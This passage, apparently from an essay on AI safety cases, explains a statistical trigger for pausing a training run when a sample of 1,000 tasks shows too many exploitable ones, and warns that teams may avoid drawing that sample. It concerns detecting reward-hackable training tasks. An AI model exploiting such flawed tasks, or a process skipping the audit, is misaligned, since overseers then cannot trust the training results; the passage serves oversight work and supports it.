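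The range also determines the trigger for a pause. Even if 190 exploitable tasks remained, a sample of 1,000 tasks would contain about 4 of them on average, and the chance of it containing 10 or more would be less than 1%. Finding 10 or more would therefore mean the estimate was almost certainly too low, most likely because the planted flaws were easier to find than the real ones.

An entry like this takes much more work than the original guideline, and twenty-five of them could turn into the paper safety that Feakins and colleagues describe. They mention an older term, "shelf-ware", for safety cases that nobody updates. A team that wants its run to continue also has a reason not to draw the sample that might stop it. Someone outside the team should draw it, and the entry should lapse on 8 March if nobody has. If it lapses, the safety case would have to treat the dataset as unreviewed.
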